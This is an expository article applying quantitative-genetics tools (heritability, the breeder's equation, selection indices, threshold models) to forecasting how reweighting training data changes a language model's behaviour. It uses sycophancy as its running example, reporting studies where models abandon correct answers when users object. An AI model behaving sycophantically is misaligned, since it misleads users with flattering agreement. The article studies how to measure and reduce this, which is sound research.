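# Predicting how a language model's behaviour shifts when its training data are reweighted, using methods from quantitative genetics

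## The question and the terms borrowed from genetics

A language model gets most of its behaviour from its training data, and its developers decide how much weight to give each kind of data. In principle, they could predict how a change in the data will shift the behaviour. Quantitative genetics, the study of traits such as height or milk yield that depend on many genes, has tools for this kind of prediction. Breeders use them to estimate how much a herd will change if only some of its animals have offspring.

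Suppose a developer has a model that is too sycophantic, meaning that it abandons correct answers when a user objects. The developer can drop 5% of the fine-tuning data, the examples that turn a general text predictor into an assistant. How much will the rate of sycophancy fall, and which other behaviours will change?

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows why the effect of reweighting training data is hard to guess. The researchers studied a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its rate of sycophancy rose from 12% to 32% during one stage of fine-tuning on about 260,000 examples. If every example contributed equally, removing 5% of them would lower the rate by one percentage point. But 75,000 examples drawn at random from the half of the data that caused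 most of the rise were enough to produce the full rise. Removing the 60,000 examples that an attribution method ranked as most likely to be responsible barely changed the rate. Each example in that influential half pairs a better answer from one model with a worse answer from another. When the researchers swapped the two labels and trained on that half alone, the rate was 0.6% instead of 35%. The data therefore affect this behaviour very strongly, although the researchers did not find a small subset that was responsible.

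The side effects are no easier to foresee. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded three sets of human judgments about which of two answers is better. People tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user, but often in cases where the user was right. In one set, HH-RLHF, this preference was 14.5 percentage points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. A developer who removed the agreeable examples from that set would lose a good deal of warranted agreement along with the flattery.

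### Training data and their weights

Developers train a model in stages. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining, midtraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining continues on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked answers. Fine-tuning then has several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, each example has two answers to one prompt, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

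A data group is any set of examples that developers weight together, such as a source or a topic. The mixture is the full list of weights. In Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, web pages had a weight of 76.1%, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.9% and mathematical web pages 2.6%. The raw collection was about 87% web pages and 1.5% code. Reweighting means changing the proportions, which here involved training on the code about three times and leaving out two thirds of the web documents. Groups can also be much finer. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web text into 480 groups, using 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. Curation is a broader term that also covers removing, adding and rewriting examples.

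### From a behaviour to a number

A trait (φ) is a number that measures a behaviour of one trained model. Blank and colleagues took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly at first. A simulated user then objected in eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model acknowledge its mistake. Their trait is the share of answers that change from right to wrong, averaged over the eleven objections.

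Other definitions of sycophancy give different rates. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a question as sycophantic if at least one stated wrong opinion flips an answer that the model otherwise demonstrably gets right. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate was 32.8% in the basic test and 38.6% when the user pushed back without offering an opinion. For Gemma-2-9B-it, the rate with such pushback was 0.8%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement, which requires judging whether the user's claim is valid. A forecast that "sycophancy will fall by three points" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the test.

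The measured rate is uncertain even on a fixed test, because another thousand questions would give a slightly different rate. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a rate of 12% on 1,000 independent questions, it is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000), or about one percentage point, which is as large as the entire fall predicted under the equal-blame guess. Averaging over eleven objections reduces the standard error somewhat, but less than asking eleven times as many questions would. If a second model grades the answers, its mistakes add more error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader agreed with the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 answers.

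Training itself adds a larger and more awkward source of variation, the random seed, which is the number that starts a program's random choices. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that the seed determines the order of the training batches and the initial parameter values. Two runs on identical data with different seeds therefore produce different models. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model trained with the same data and settings scored either 0.73 or 0.82 on a test of harmfulness, depending on the seed.

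Detecting the effect of a modest change in data takes many training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model for Greek, found that changing the seed moved results more than any change of data or recipe it tried. It estimates that detecting an effect of 6.3 percentage points takes about 11 runs per arm, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so at the same level of noise a one-point effect would need more than 400 per arm. Some traits are more stable. In the same study, the model's written reasoning stayed entirely in Greek across three seeds.

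### What the genetic terms mean

A gene variant is a version of a stretch of DNA that often differs from the alternative by a single letter. People inherit one copy of most of their DNA from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. A variant's effect on a trait is additive if each copy shifts the trait by the same amount. *Polygenic Model in Traits*, a university lecture, gives an example in which people without the variant are 170 cm tall, those with one copy are 170.5 cm and those with two are 171 cm.

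A trait is polygenic if it comes from many such small effects. Height is the standard example. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) compared 5.4 million people and, according to *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities*, found 12,111 independent variants. Each changes height by less than a millimetre. Adding up so many small independent contributions produces a bell curve, and in 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher used this fact to reconcile continuous variation in height with Mendel's discrete inheritance.

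The additive model writes a person's trait as a weighted sum, and the same form carries over to a model and its mixture:

y = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₖgₖ + ε

φ = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₖwₖ + e

In the upper line, g is the number of copies of each variant, β is its effect, and ε is everything else, including environment and chance. In the lower line, w is the weight of each data group and a is its effect, the change in the trait per unit of weight. The remainder e contains seed variation, measurement error and interactions. An interaction is any departure from the sum of the separate effects, such as when two data groups together change the trait by more than that sum.

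Researchers still dispute how well the sum works for human traits. In *Open problems in human trait genetics*, Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial (2022) report that 69% of 2,748 twin studies fit a purely additive account, and that more flexible predictors have mostly failed to beat linear ones. They also note that researchers who look for interactions often find them. These findings are not evidence about language models, where additivity has to be tested separately.

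To find the βs, geneticists run a genome-wide association study (GWAS). They test each variant separately in a large group of people to see whether the trait rises or falls with the number of copies a person carries. The genome allows roughly a million independent tests, so the usual false-positive rate of one in twenty would produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore usually require a p-value below 5 in 100 million. A variant that passes may not affect the trait itself. It may tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that does (linkage), or it may be more common in people whose ancestry is also associated with a diet or climate that affects the trait (confounding).

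Heritability is a ratio of variances, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Narrow-sense heritability (h²) divides the variance due to additive genetic effects by the total variance of the trait in a population. Broad-sense heritability (H²) uses the variance due to all genetic effects, including interactions, as the numerator. Breeders use the narrow version, and according to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, the term arose in the 1930s as a measure of how sensitive farm traits are to selective breeding. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* cites recent whole-genome estimates of about 0.7 for height and 0.3 for body mass index.

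An h² of 0.7 for height describes differences within one population under its present conditions. It does not mean that genes supply 70% of anyone's height. Brandes and colleagues expect the heritability of height to rise as societies grow richer, because nutrition then varies less. *Which mouse multiparental population is right for your study?* points out that measurement error lowers heritability by inflating the total variance.

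For trained models, this implies that a low h² may only mean that the developer tried similar mixtures. In an invented example, fifty models are trained on different mixtures. Additive data effects spread their sycophancy rates with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 3 percentage points, seeds contribute another 3, and measurement contributes 1. If these sources are independent, their variances add, and h² is 9 / (9 + 9 + 1), or 0.47. If the mixtures were half as different from one another, every effect a would stay the same, but h² would fall to 2.25 / (2.25 + 9 + 1), or 0.18.

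Geneticists use two quantities to describe selection. If a farmer's sheep average 4 kg of wool and the ones chosen for breeding average 5 kg, the selection differential (S) is 1 kg. If their lambs average 4.3 kg of wool as adults, the response to selection (R) is 0.3 kg. The breeder's equation predicts R by multiplying S by h².

### Two ways to draw the analogy

Researchers apply these ideas to language models in two different ways, and terms such as "population" and "trait" mean different things in each.

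| | Population of models | Pool of outputs or examples |
|---|---|---|
| One member | A trained model | One answer to a prompt, or one training example |
| Trait | The model's rate on a fixed test | The score of a single text, averaged over the pool |
| Part of the genes | Weights of the data groups | No direct counterpart; each text simply has a score |
| Selection | Choosing the mixture that gives the better models | Keeping some examples, or making some answers more probable |
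| Next generation | Models trained on the chosen mixture | The model after further training, and its answers |
| Example | Ettinger and colleagues' small models on random mixtures | Reinforcement learning in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* |

Ettinger and colleagues built a population of models to choose their pretraining mixture. They trained 30-million-parameter models, each on a different random mixture, using about five times as many models as data groups. For each task, they fitted a regression that predicts the score from the mixture weights. This resembles a GWAS, with mixture weights in place of variant counts, except that the regression uses all the weights together. The traits were measures of ability in areas such as mathematics and code. The same method could be applied unchanged to a sycophancy rate, provided a test for it gives a usable signal in such small models.

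*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats each prompt with its answer as one member of a population, and training as a process that changes how often each member occurs. A scoring function assigns every member a number, and the trait level is the average score, weighted by each member's probability. In one experiment, the prompts are arithmetic questions with a wrong hint from the user, and an answer scores 1 if it matches the hint and 0 otherwise. To separate sycophancy from ordinary error, the paper compares this with how often the model gives the same wrong answer when the hint suggests a different answer. An answer's score does not depend on which version of the model produced it, so the average can change only if the answers' frequencies change.

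Confusing the two pictures leads to bad predictions, as the Olmo 3 preference data show. Models trained on these data come out far more sycophantic, so the data have a large positive effect when viewed as an ingredient in a population of models. Blank and colleagues also had a model score how far each answer in the data endorses the user's stance. The better answers showed agreement 5.93% of the time and the worse ones 6.41%. Viewed as a pool, then, the data select very slightly against agreement, and one would wrongly expect sycophancy to stay the same or fall slightly. A text's score and the effect of training on it are separate quantities, and only an experiment can establish how closely they are related.

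### Where the analogy is weak

The weights of the data groups must sum to one, so a group can gain weight only if others lose it, and the effect of the change depends on which others do. Genetics differs here, because a geneticist can imagine a person with one more copy of a variant and the rest of the genome unchanged. Suppose a developer drops a group of weight w and effect a, and scales up the rest in proportion. If the average effect of the rest is ā, the additive equation gives a change in the trait of w × (ā − a).

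If the 5% cut is random, the removed group has the same composition as what remains, so a equals ā and the predicted change is zero, apart from any effect of training on less data. This agrees with what Blank and colleagues saw when they trained on random subsets of 75,000 or more. If the equation held for every possible mixture, a would be the sycophancy rate of a model trained on that group alone, which cannot exceed 100%. Removing the worst possible 5% could then lower the rate by at most five percentage points. A larger fall would be evidence of interactions, or of an equation that holds only near the current mixture.

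Training data also have no chromosomes or parents. Genetic variants correlate mainly because neighbours on a chromosome are inherited together. A child receives one of each parent's two copies at random, which gives geneticists a natural experiment in every family. Texts correlate because they share an author, a website or a filter, and no comparable process randomises them. The closest equivalent to relatives is a set of repeat runs on one mixture with different seeds. Researchers can estimate heritability in inbred mice from how alike the animals within a strain are, because those animals are near copies of each other, and repeat runs would allow the same calculation.

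The order of training also matters, whereas a genome is complete from conception. Midtraining accounted for under 2% of Olmo 3's tokens, yet its developers designed it to improve the model's abilities broadly. The training method matters as well. When Blank and colleagues used only the better answers from the preference data, for supervised fine-tuning, sycophancy rose by less than half as much. An effect a is therefore specific to a data group, a training stage and a training method.

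Developers have a large advantage over human geneticists, who, as Brandes and colleagues stress, cannot run controlled experiments on people. A developer can assign mixtures at random, which removes most of the confounding found in a GWAS and makes the work more like plant and animal breeding. But experiments on large models are expensive. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or about $2.75 million at market rates, so the experiments on its mixture used models a thousand times smaller. Smaller models may also be less repeatable. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions diverged partway through training and later became more similar again only in the larger models.

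## What theory predicts when data are reweighted

With an estimate of each data group's effect, a developer can turn the additive equation into a forecast. If each weight w changes by a small amount Δw, the trait changes by approximately

Δφ ≈ a₁Δw₁ + a₂Δw₂ + … + aₖΔwₖ

The trait is an unknown function of all the weights. A smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so the change in the trait is approximately the sum of the slope in each direction times the distance moved in that direction. Each effect a is one of those slopes. This is a first-order approximation, because it ignores how the slopes change along the way. Developers can estimate the slopes by training models on different mixtures, or from gradients using influence functions.

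Suppose a developer raises the weight of code from 7% to 9% of the training mixture and lowers that of web pages by two points. Suppose also that *a* is −20 percentage points of sycophancy per unit of weight for code and +5 for web pages, where one unit is the change from 0% to 100% of the mixture. The forecast is (0.02 × −20) + (−0.02 × 5), a fall of 0.5 percentage points. Because the weights must sum to one, only the differences between groups matter. Giving more weight to a group that raises sycophancy can therefore still lower the rate, if that weight comes from a group that raises it more.

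### What the formula assumes

The formula is accurate only for small changes in the weights. Suppose that curvature reduces the real fall in this example from 0.5 points to 0.4, an error of 0.1. Errors of this kind grow with the square of the change, so moving eight points of weight instead of two would quadruple the forecast to 2.0 points but multiply the error by sixteen, to 1.6. The real fall would still be only 0.4 points. One way to check for curvature is to make the change at half size as well and see whether the trait moves half as far.

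Curvature is especially misleading when the response saturates. In Olmo 3, 75,000 random examples reproduced the full rise in sycophancy, which suggests a curve that climbs steeply and then levels off. Where the curve is level, every slope is close to zero, so the formula correctly predicts that a small cut to the data will do little. But adding up those near-zero effects would lead to the wrong conclusion that the data as a whole had no influence.

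Effects must also be additive. If code reduces sycophancy only in models that have seen many worked answers, the effect of reweighting both code and worked answers includes a term proportional to the product of the two changes in weight. When both changes are small, their product is much smaller than either. Forecasts of modest changes can therefore be accurate even if interactions are common.

The effects must also be stable, meaning that a group must remain the same sort of data when its weight changes. Olmo 3's developers gave code more weight by repeating it about three times, and a model probably learns less from a third pass over a document than from the first. Collecting new code instead might bring in code of a different quality.

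Finally, the training recipe must stay fixed. Effects are specific to a training stage and method, and they may also depend on model size, data order and any later stages.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders seldom know the effect of any particular gene, so they forecast from the traits of whole animals and plants. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter by Walsh and Lynch, derives their equation from a plot of offspring against the average of their two parents. If the points scatter around a straight line, its slope is ordinarily the narrow-sense heritability, h². The slope is below one because exceptional parents owe part of their advantage to luck or good conditions, which their offspring do not inherit. When the selected parents exceed the population average by S, their offspring exceed it by

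R = h²S

LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* gives figures from a maize experiment in Illinois. In 1897 the average oil content was 4.78%. The 24 individuals chosen for breeding averaged 5.2%, and their offspring averaged 5.1%. The selection differential S was 0.42 percentage points and the response R was 0.32, so the heritability h² was 0.32 / 0.42, or 0.76. Breeders call a heritability calculated from the observed response to selection a realised heritability.

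The equation applies directly to a population of models. In the earlier invented example, fifty models had sycophancy rates with a total standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points and an h² of 0.47. Suppose the developer picks the five models with the lowest rates, which are the bottom tenth. *Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2023) gives the average of the top tenth of a bell curve as 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and by symmetry the bottom tenth averages the same distance below it. The chosen models' rates are therefore about 7.7 points below average. If the developer averages their mixtures and trains new models on the result, the equation predicts an improvement of 3.6 points. The other four points of the chosen models' advantage came from chance effects of the random seed and measurement error.

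A developer can also retrain on the single best mixture without averaging it with others, which resembles breeding from clones. A clone inherits favourable combinations of genes intact, so broad-sense heritability replaces narrow-sense heritability and the response is R = H²S. In the first round, this response is at least as large as the response with averaging. However, *Short-term Changes in the Mean* explains that cloning quickly uses up the variation needed for later rounds.

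Another form of the equation separates the things a breeder can control:

R = intensity × accuracy × spread

Intensity is how far the selected animals lie from the average, in standard deviations, and depends on the fraction selected. Accuracy is the correlation between the breeder's measurements and the animals' breeding values, the additive genetic contributions they pass on. Spread is the standard deviation of breeding values. This version also covers indirect selection, such as choosing bulls by their sisters' milk yield. Data curators are in much the same position, since they can score a group of documents but cannot directly see how training on it will affect the model.

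### A corpus of 1,000 groups

A hypothetical corpus has 1,000 data groups of equal size. Here, a group's effect is the amount by which the trait falls when the developer drops the whole group. These effects follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, so about half the groups raise the trait and half lower it.

If the developer knows the effects exactly and removes the 50 groups that raise the trait most, the intensity is 2.063. The groups' average effect is 2.063 × 0.05, or 0.103 points, so removing all 50 lowers the trait by about 5.2 points. If the developer has only estimates that correlate with the true effects at 0.3, the fall is 0.3 times as large, or about 1.5 points.

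Removing only the top five groups raises the selection intensity to 2.892, but the trait falls by only about 0.7 points, even with a perfect ranking, because so few groups are removed. Now suppose that ten groups hold all the influence, five with an effect of +0.5 points each and five with an effect of −0.5. The sum of the squared effects is 2.5 in both corpora, so the total variance is the same, but removing the five positive groups lowers the trait by 2.5 points.

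| Groups removed | 1,000 small effects, perfect ranking | 1,000 small effects, accuracy 0.3 | Ten large effects, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (0.5% of the data) | 0.7 points | 0.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 50 (5%) | 5.2 points | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |

A polygenic trait barely responds to a very small cut, but it can fall much further as more groups are removed. After 50 removals, the first corpus still has about 450 groups that raise the trait, while the other has none. The totals omit a correction for scaling the remaining data back up to a full mixture, which would make the fall from removing 50 groups about 5% larger.

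As derived earlier, an additive equation that holds for every mixture allows a fall of at most five points. The fall in this example is 5.2 points, so the example can only describe slopes near the current mixture.

Accuracy greatly affects how many runs are needed to detect a change. At the noise level of the Greek fine-tuning study, a developer would need about 16 runs per arm to detect a fall of 5.2 points but nearly 200 to detect one of 1.5, so with too few runs a cut that should have worked can easily look like a failure.

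Measuring each data group more carefully improves accuracy, but it uses training runs that could have tested other groups. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* describes the same trade-off for a breeder who can make 500 measurements and must keep 50 parents. Measuring 500 animals once each lets the breeder keep the best 10%, a selection intensity of 1.75. Measuring 100 animals five times each means keeping the best half, an intensity of 0.79. If repeated measurements of one animal correlate at 0.2, averaging five makes selection 1.67 times as accurate, but the loss of intensity is larger and the response is about 25% smaller. For very noisy traits, then, rough estimates for many data groups may be more useful than careful estimates for a few.

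The three factors also help diagnose a failed cut, such as the removal of the 60,000 examples with the highest attribution scores from the Olmo 3 data. The scores may have had an accuracy near zero, or the spread may have been small. If the influential examples all have about the same effect, even a perfect ranking is of little use. Saturation would give the same result, and the failed cut alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

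### Side effects on other traits

Selecting for one trait usually changes others. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to cover this in 1979. For two traits, his equation is

R₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

R₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Each β is a selection gradient, which measures how strongly selection favours a trait when the other trait is held constant. G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the additive genetic variances of the two traits, and G₁₂ is the additive genetic covariance between the traits. G₁₂ is positive if the genes that raise one trait tend to raise the other. When a breeder selects only on the first trait, β₂ is zero, but the second trait still changes by G₁₂β₁.

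Suppose that each group in the 1,000-group corpus also affects how often the model agrees with users who are right (warranted agreement), and that these effects have the same spread as the effects on sycophancy and correlate with them at 0.6. Removing the 50 most sycophancy-inducing groups would then lower sycophancy by 5.2 points and warranted agreement by 0.6 × 5.2, or 3.1 points. Inaccurate estimates of the effects on sycophancy would shrink both changes by the same proportion, provided that the errors are unrelated to the effects on warranted agreement.

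The developer can avoid this side effect by ranking the groups on a selection index, a weighted sum of several traits that breeders use. Here the index would be a group's effect on sycophancy minus 0.6 times its effect on warranted agreement. Removing the 50 groups with the highest index lowers sycophancy by 4.1 points and on average leaves warranted agreement unchanged. At a correlation of 0.95, the same approach would lower sycophancy by only 1.6 points. The index also requires estimates for both traits and does not protect traits that nobody measured.

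A correlation between two behaviours is not enough to predict such side effects. If two traits correlate only because the environment affects both, selection on one does not shift the other in the next generation. Similarly, two behaviours may rise and fall together across training seeds on one data mixture, but a change in the data may shift one without the other.

Selection on the Illinois maize had large side effects. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reports that between generations 65 and 100 of selection for high oil, oil rose from 161 to 224 grams per kilogram, while starch fell from 435 to 336. But selecting in opposite directions did not always have opposite side effects. Over the first 70 generations, protein rose from 109 to about 150 grams per kilogram both in the strain selected for high oil and in the one selected for low oil. If G had been constant, protein should have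 moved in opposite directions in the two strains. Similarly, adding a kind of training data may not have the reverse side effects of removing it.

### Why many small effects make prediction easier

Selection changes the population that the breeder's equation describes. Favoured variants become more common, and they stop contributing variation once every animal carries them. The infinitesimal model explains why this can take a long time. In the definition given in *The infinitesimal model* (Barton, Etheridge and Véber, 2017), the genetic values of siblings follow a bell curve around their parents' average, and the width of the curve does not depend on the parents' trait values. The paper proves that this holds for a trait with M additive genes up to an error of order 1/√M, so it becomes exact as the number of genes grows.

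Suppose a fully heritable trait is the sum of 10,000 equal and independent contributions. Each contribution accounts for a ten-thousandth of the trait's variance, so its correlation with the trait is 0.01. Breeding from the top 5% moves the trait's mean by 2.06 standard deviations, but moves the mean of each contribution by only 0.02 of its own standard deviation. The trait's mean changes a lot because 10,000 small shifts add up, while the variation at any one gene stays almost the same.

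By the same arithmetic, gentle reweighting looks better than deletion. In the 1,000-group corpus, a developer who knew the sign of every effect could cut the weight of each harmful group by 10% and raise the weight of each helpful group by 10%. This would lower the trait by about 4 points, nearly as much as deleting the worst 50 groups, without removing any group. The new mixture would also differ only slightly from the old in any one direction, which suits a formula that is valid only for small changes.

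Barton (2022), in *The "New Synthesis"*, writes that the infinitesimal model still applies when genes interact, provided that the variation in the population is small compared with the extremes that selection could eventually reach. Strong linkage is a greater problem. *The infinitesimal model with dominance* (2023) notes that genes inherited in blocks act as fewer independent units, which can make the bell-curve approximation fail. Similarly, a corpus with 1,000 nominal groups may have far fewer independent ones if a single quality filter moves most of the weights together.

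The breeder's equation has weaker mathematical support than its wide use suggests. Turelli (2017), in *Fisher's infinitesimal model*, distinguishes the result about siblings from the stronger assumption that a whole population keeps a bell-shaped distribution during selection. The breeder's equation relies on the second, which mathematicians can justify only for weak selection or selection of a special form. Even so, errors stay fairly small in a wide range of models with intense selection, and Turelli regards the reason as an open problem.

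The model's random shuffling of genes has no counterpart when data mixtures are averaged. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, which creates new variation among siblings in every generation. In a large, randomly mating population, this shuffling supplies half of the genetic variance. But averaging a mixture that has 60% web pages with one that has 80% always gives 70%. Victorian biologists worried about this kind of blending inheritance because it would destroy the variation that natural selection needs. If a developer repeatedly averages random pairs of mixtures, the variance halves each time, so an eighth remains after three rounds. Further progress then depends on adding new data or deliberately varying the mixture.

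### Threshold traits

Some traits, such as having a disease, are either present or absent even though many genes influence them. Geneticists explain this with liability, an unobserved quantity that is the sum of many small effects and varies continuously. The trait appears when an individual's liability exceeds a threshold.

The same idea can describe a misbehaviour that seems to appear suddenly. Suppose that each of a model's answers has a liability, that liabilities follow a bell curve, and that an answer is bad if its liability exceeds a threshold. A change in the data then shifts the whole curve.

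| Average liability, in standard deviations from the threshold | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% |
| −2 | 2.3% |
| −1 | 15.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% |
| +1 | 84.1% |

Each row represents an equal step in the underlying quantity, but the first step adds about 2 percentage points and the third adds 34. A developer who tested only the first step would greatly underestimate the change from the next two. If the answers' liabilities were more tightly bunched, the rise would look like a jump.

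The remedy is to forecast on the liability scale and convert the result back to a rate. On this scale, the rise in Olmo 3's sycophancy from 12% to 32% is a shift of 0.71 standard deviations. The same shift would take a model that starts at 1% to about 5%, and one that starts at 50% to 76%. Models with equal shifts in liability can therefore show very different changes in percentage points. The conversion would not change the ranking of the data groups, because it scales all their effects by the same factor.

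Nobody observes liability directly, so it is easy to use it to explain results after the fact. The liability model is worth using only if effects vary less on the liability scale than in percentage points when developers repeat the same data change at different starting rates of the behaviour.

### How the predictions have fared in biology

The Illinois experiment, the most famous demonstration of sustained response to selection, began in 1896 with a single variety of maize. Each year the researchers bred from about a fifth of the ears they analysed. The high-oil strain went from 4.7% oil to 22.1% by 2004, far outside the range of the original plants. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* (2012) reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference between the high-oil and low-oil strains, and that none accounted for more than 2% of it. When researchers reversed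 the direction of selection after 48 generations, the maize responded again, so the variation had not run out. However, Dudley reports no progress after generation 76 in the low-protein strain or in the low-oil strain, whose oil content could not fall below zero.

Predicting how much the maize would change was much harder. Leng (1961), in *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, used the heritability realised in one decade to predict the response in the next. Of 24 predictions, 14 were too high, 5 were too low and 5 were reasonably accurate. Earlier researchers had instead extended trend lines, and at most three of their 12 predictions came true. Heritability itself was changing. According to Dudley, realised heritability for oil averaged 0.50 over the first nine generations, compared with 0.76 from the single harvest. By generations 59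 to 88 it was 0.08.

Leng predicted oil content much more accurately than the breeder's equation did by dividing it into two physical components, the size of the germ, which holds most of the oil, and the percentage of oil in the germ. Leng extended the trend in each component from generation 40 and predicted 14.9% oil for the high strain at generation 60. The breeder's equation predicted 17.2%, and the actual figure was 14.8%. For the low strain, the component method predicted 0.65%, the equation predicted 1.20%, and the actual figure was 0.77%. These two results are limited evidence that knowing how a trait arises can improve on a purely statistical forecast.

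The equation predicts well over a single generation under controlled conditions. *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait* (2022) describes it as usually reasonably accurate in breeding and laboratory experiments, but much less reliable in wild populations. Pujol, Blanchet and colleagues (2018) write in *The Missing Response to Selection in the Wild* that a lack of response seems to be the norm in long-term studies of wild populations, even where researchers have found both heritable variation and selection.

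*Bigger Is Fitter* (2017), for example, used ten years of data on snow voles in the Alps, where heavier voles survived better and had more young. The selection differential was 0.86 grams and heritability was 0.21, so the breeder's equation predicted a genetic gain of 0.17 grams a year, but average body mass did not change significantly. When the researchers separated the genetic part of the variation from the rest, they found that the voles were evolving to be lighter.

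*The danger of applying the breeder's equation in observational studies* (Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson, 2010) identifies a general reason for such failures. The equation assumes that the trait itself causes the difference in survival or reproduction, or at least that researchers have measured every correlated trait that does. A good territory might make a vole both heavier and more fertile, but its offspring would not inherit either advantage through their genes. The paper recommends the Robertson–Price identity, which is related to the Price equation and requires fewer assumptions about causes than the breeder's equation does.

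Pujol and colleagues add several other explanations. Relatives often share an environment, which makes traits look more heritable than they are. Estimates of heritability and selection have wide margins of error. Selection may change direction from year to year, or a trait that selection favours may be genetically correlated with one it opposes. A changing environment can hide a genetic response that did occur.

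Some wild populations do follow the predictions. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* (2019) found a reasonable match for when red deer give birth, though its authors warn that this could partly be coincidence. *Micro-evolutionary response of spring migration timing in a wild seabird* (2023) found similar agreement for common terns.

### Whether a training run is more like a farm or the wild

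A developer who sets the data weights knows exactly what selection took place, as a breeder does. The developer can also avoid most confounding by estimating the effects of reweighting from random data mixtures. Keeping the training recipe fixed is like growing each generation in the same field. Under these conditions, a single modest reweighting corresponds to one generation of controlled breeding, the setting where the breeder's equation has predicted most accurately.

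Much data curation is further from this ideal. A developer may notice that sycophantic models had a lot of forum text in their training data and decide to remove that text. But the text may also have passed through a particular filter or come from a particular period, and the filter or period may be the real cause of the sycophancy. This is the snow vole problem, and a larger sample would not solve it. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem even when the developer controls the reward, because training favours every feature of an answer that correlates with a high score, including features nobody measures.

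Moving from small test models to a large one is a change of environment, and Pujol and colleagues consider it unreliable to carry estimates of heritability and selection from one population or setting to another. Repeated rounds of curation also raise the problem seen in Illinois, where, even with a known selection rule and more than half a century of records, most forecasts for the following decade were wrong. Developers can limit that error by estimating the effects again after each round, but this requires another set of training runs.

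## How much of a behaviour's variation the data explain

The breeder's equation requires a value for h². Geneticists estimate it by partitioning variance, or dividing a trait's variance among its sources. Developers can do the same with a set of models, provided that some were trained on the same data mixture.

### Dividing up the variance of a set of models

Suppose a developer draws 100 random mixtures, trains two models on each with different seeds, and measures the sycophancy rate of all 200 models. The rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so the total variance is 16.

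Two models trained on the same mixture differ only by chance, and the average squared difference within such a pair is 8. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, so the seed variance is 4. The other 12 of the total variance of 16 must come from the mixtures. The developer then regresses the rate on the weights of the data groups. The fitted values are sums of separate effects and have a variance of 9. The remaining 3 comes from interactions and curvature, which such sums cannot reproduce.

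| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Additive effects of data groups | 9 | 0.56 (h²) |
| Interactions and curvature | 3 | 0.19 |
| Seed | 4 | 0.25 |

The broad-sense share, H², is (9 + 3) / 16, or 0.75. A forecast uses H² if the developer retrains on the chosen mixtures unchanged, as in breeding from clones, and h² if the developer averages the mixtures first.

A regression also fits some noise. With 20 data groups, 19 weights are free to vary, and a regression with 19 predictors explains about 19% of the variance in 100 random numbers. The developer should therefore measure the fit on mixtures the regression was not fitted to.

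The design also determines which variation counts as chance. If every run draws a fresh sample of documents from each group, differences between the samples add to the seed variance, even though they are an effect of the data. If both runs in a pair use the same documents in a different order, those differences become part of the 3 units labelled as interactions.

### The same calculation in yeast

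In *Finding the sources of missing heritability in a yeast cross*, Bloom, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2012) crossed a laboratory strain of yeast with a wine strain, read the DNA of 1,008 offspring, and measured 46 traits. Each trait was growth under a particular condition, such as an unusual temperature or sugar. Each offspring carried one copy of every gene, from one parent or the other, and all the offspring grew under the same conditions for each trait, so the remaining sources of variation were additive effects, interactions between genes, and chance.

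The researchers estimated the broad-sense share by measuring the same offspring repeatedly, and its median across the traits was 0.77. They estimated the additive share by comparing how alike pairs of offspring were in growth with how much DNA they had in common, and its median was 0.55. From the difference between the two shares for each trait, they calculated that interactions made up 2% to 50% of the genetic variance, with a median of 25%. The figure in the invented example above is also 25% (3 out of 12).

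The interactions were much harder to identify. The researchers found 78 interacting pairs of DNA regions, but in the typical trait with any such pairs, the pairs explained only about 3% of the genetic variance. Growth on the sugar maltose was an exception, with a single pair accounting for 76% of the gap. A developer could likewise learn that interactions between data groups matter without knowing which groups interact.

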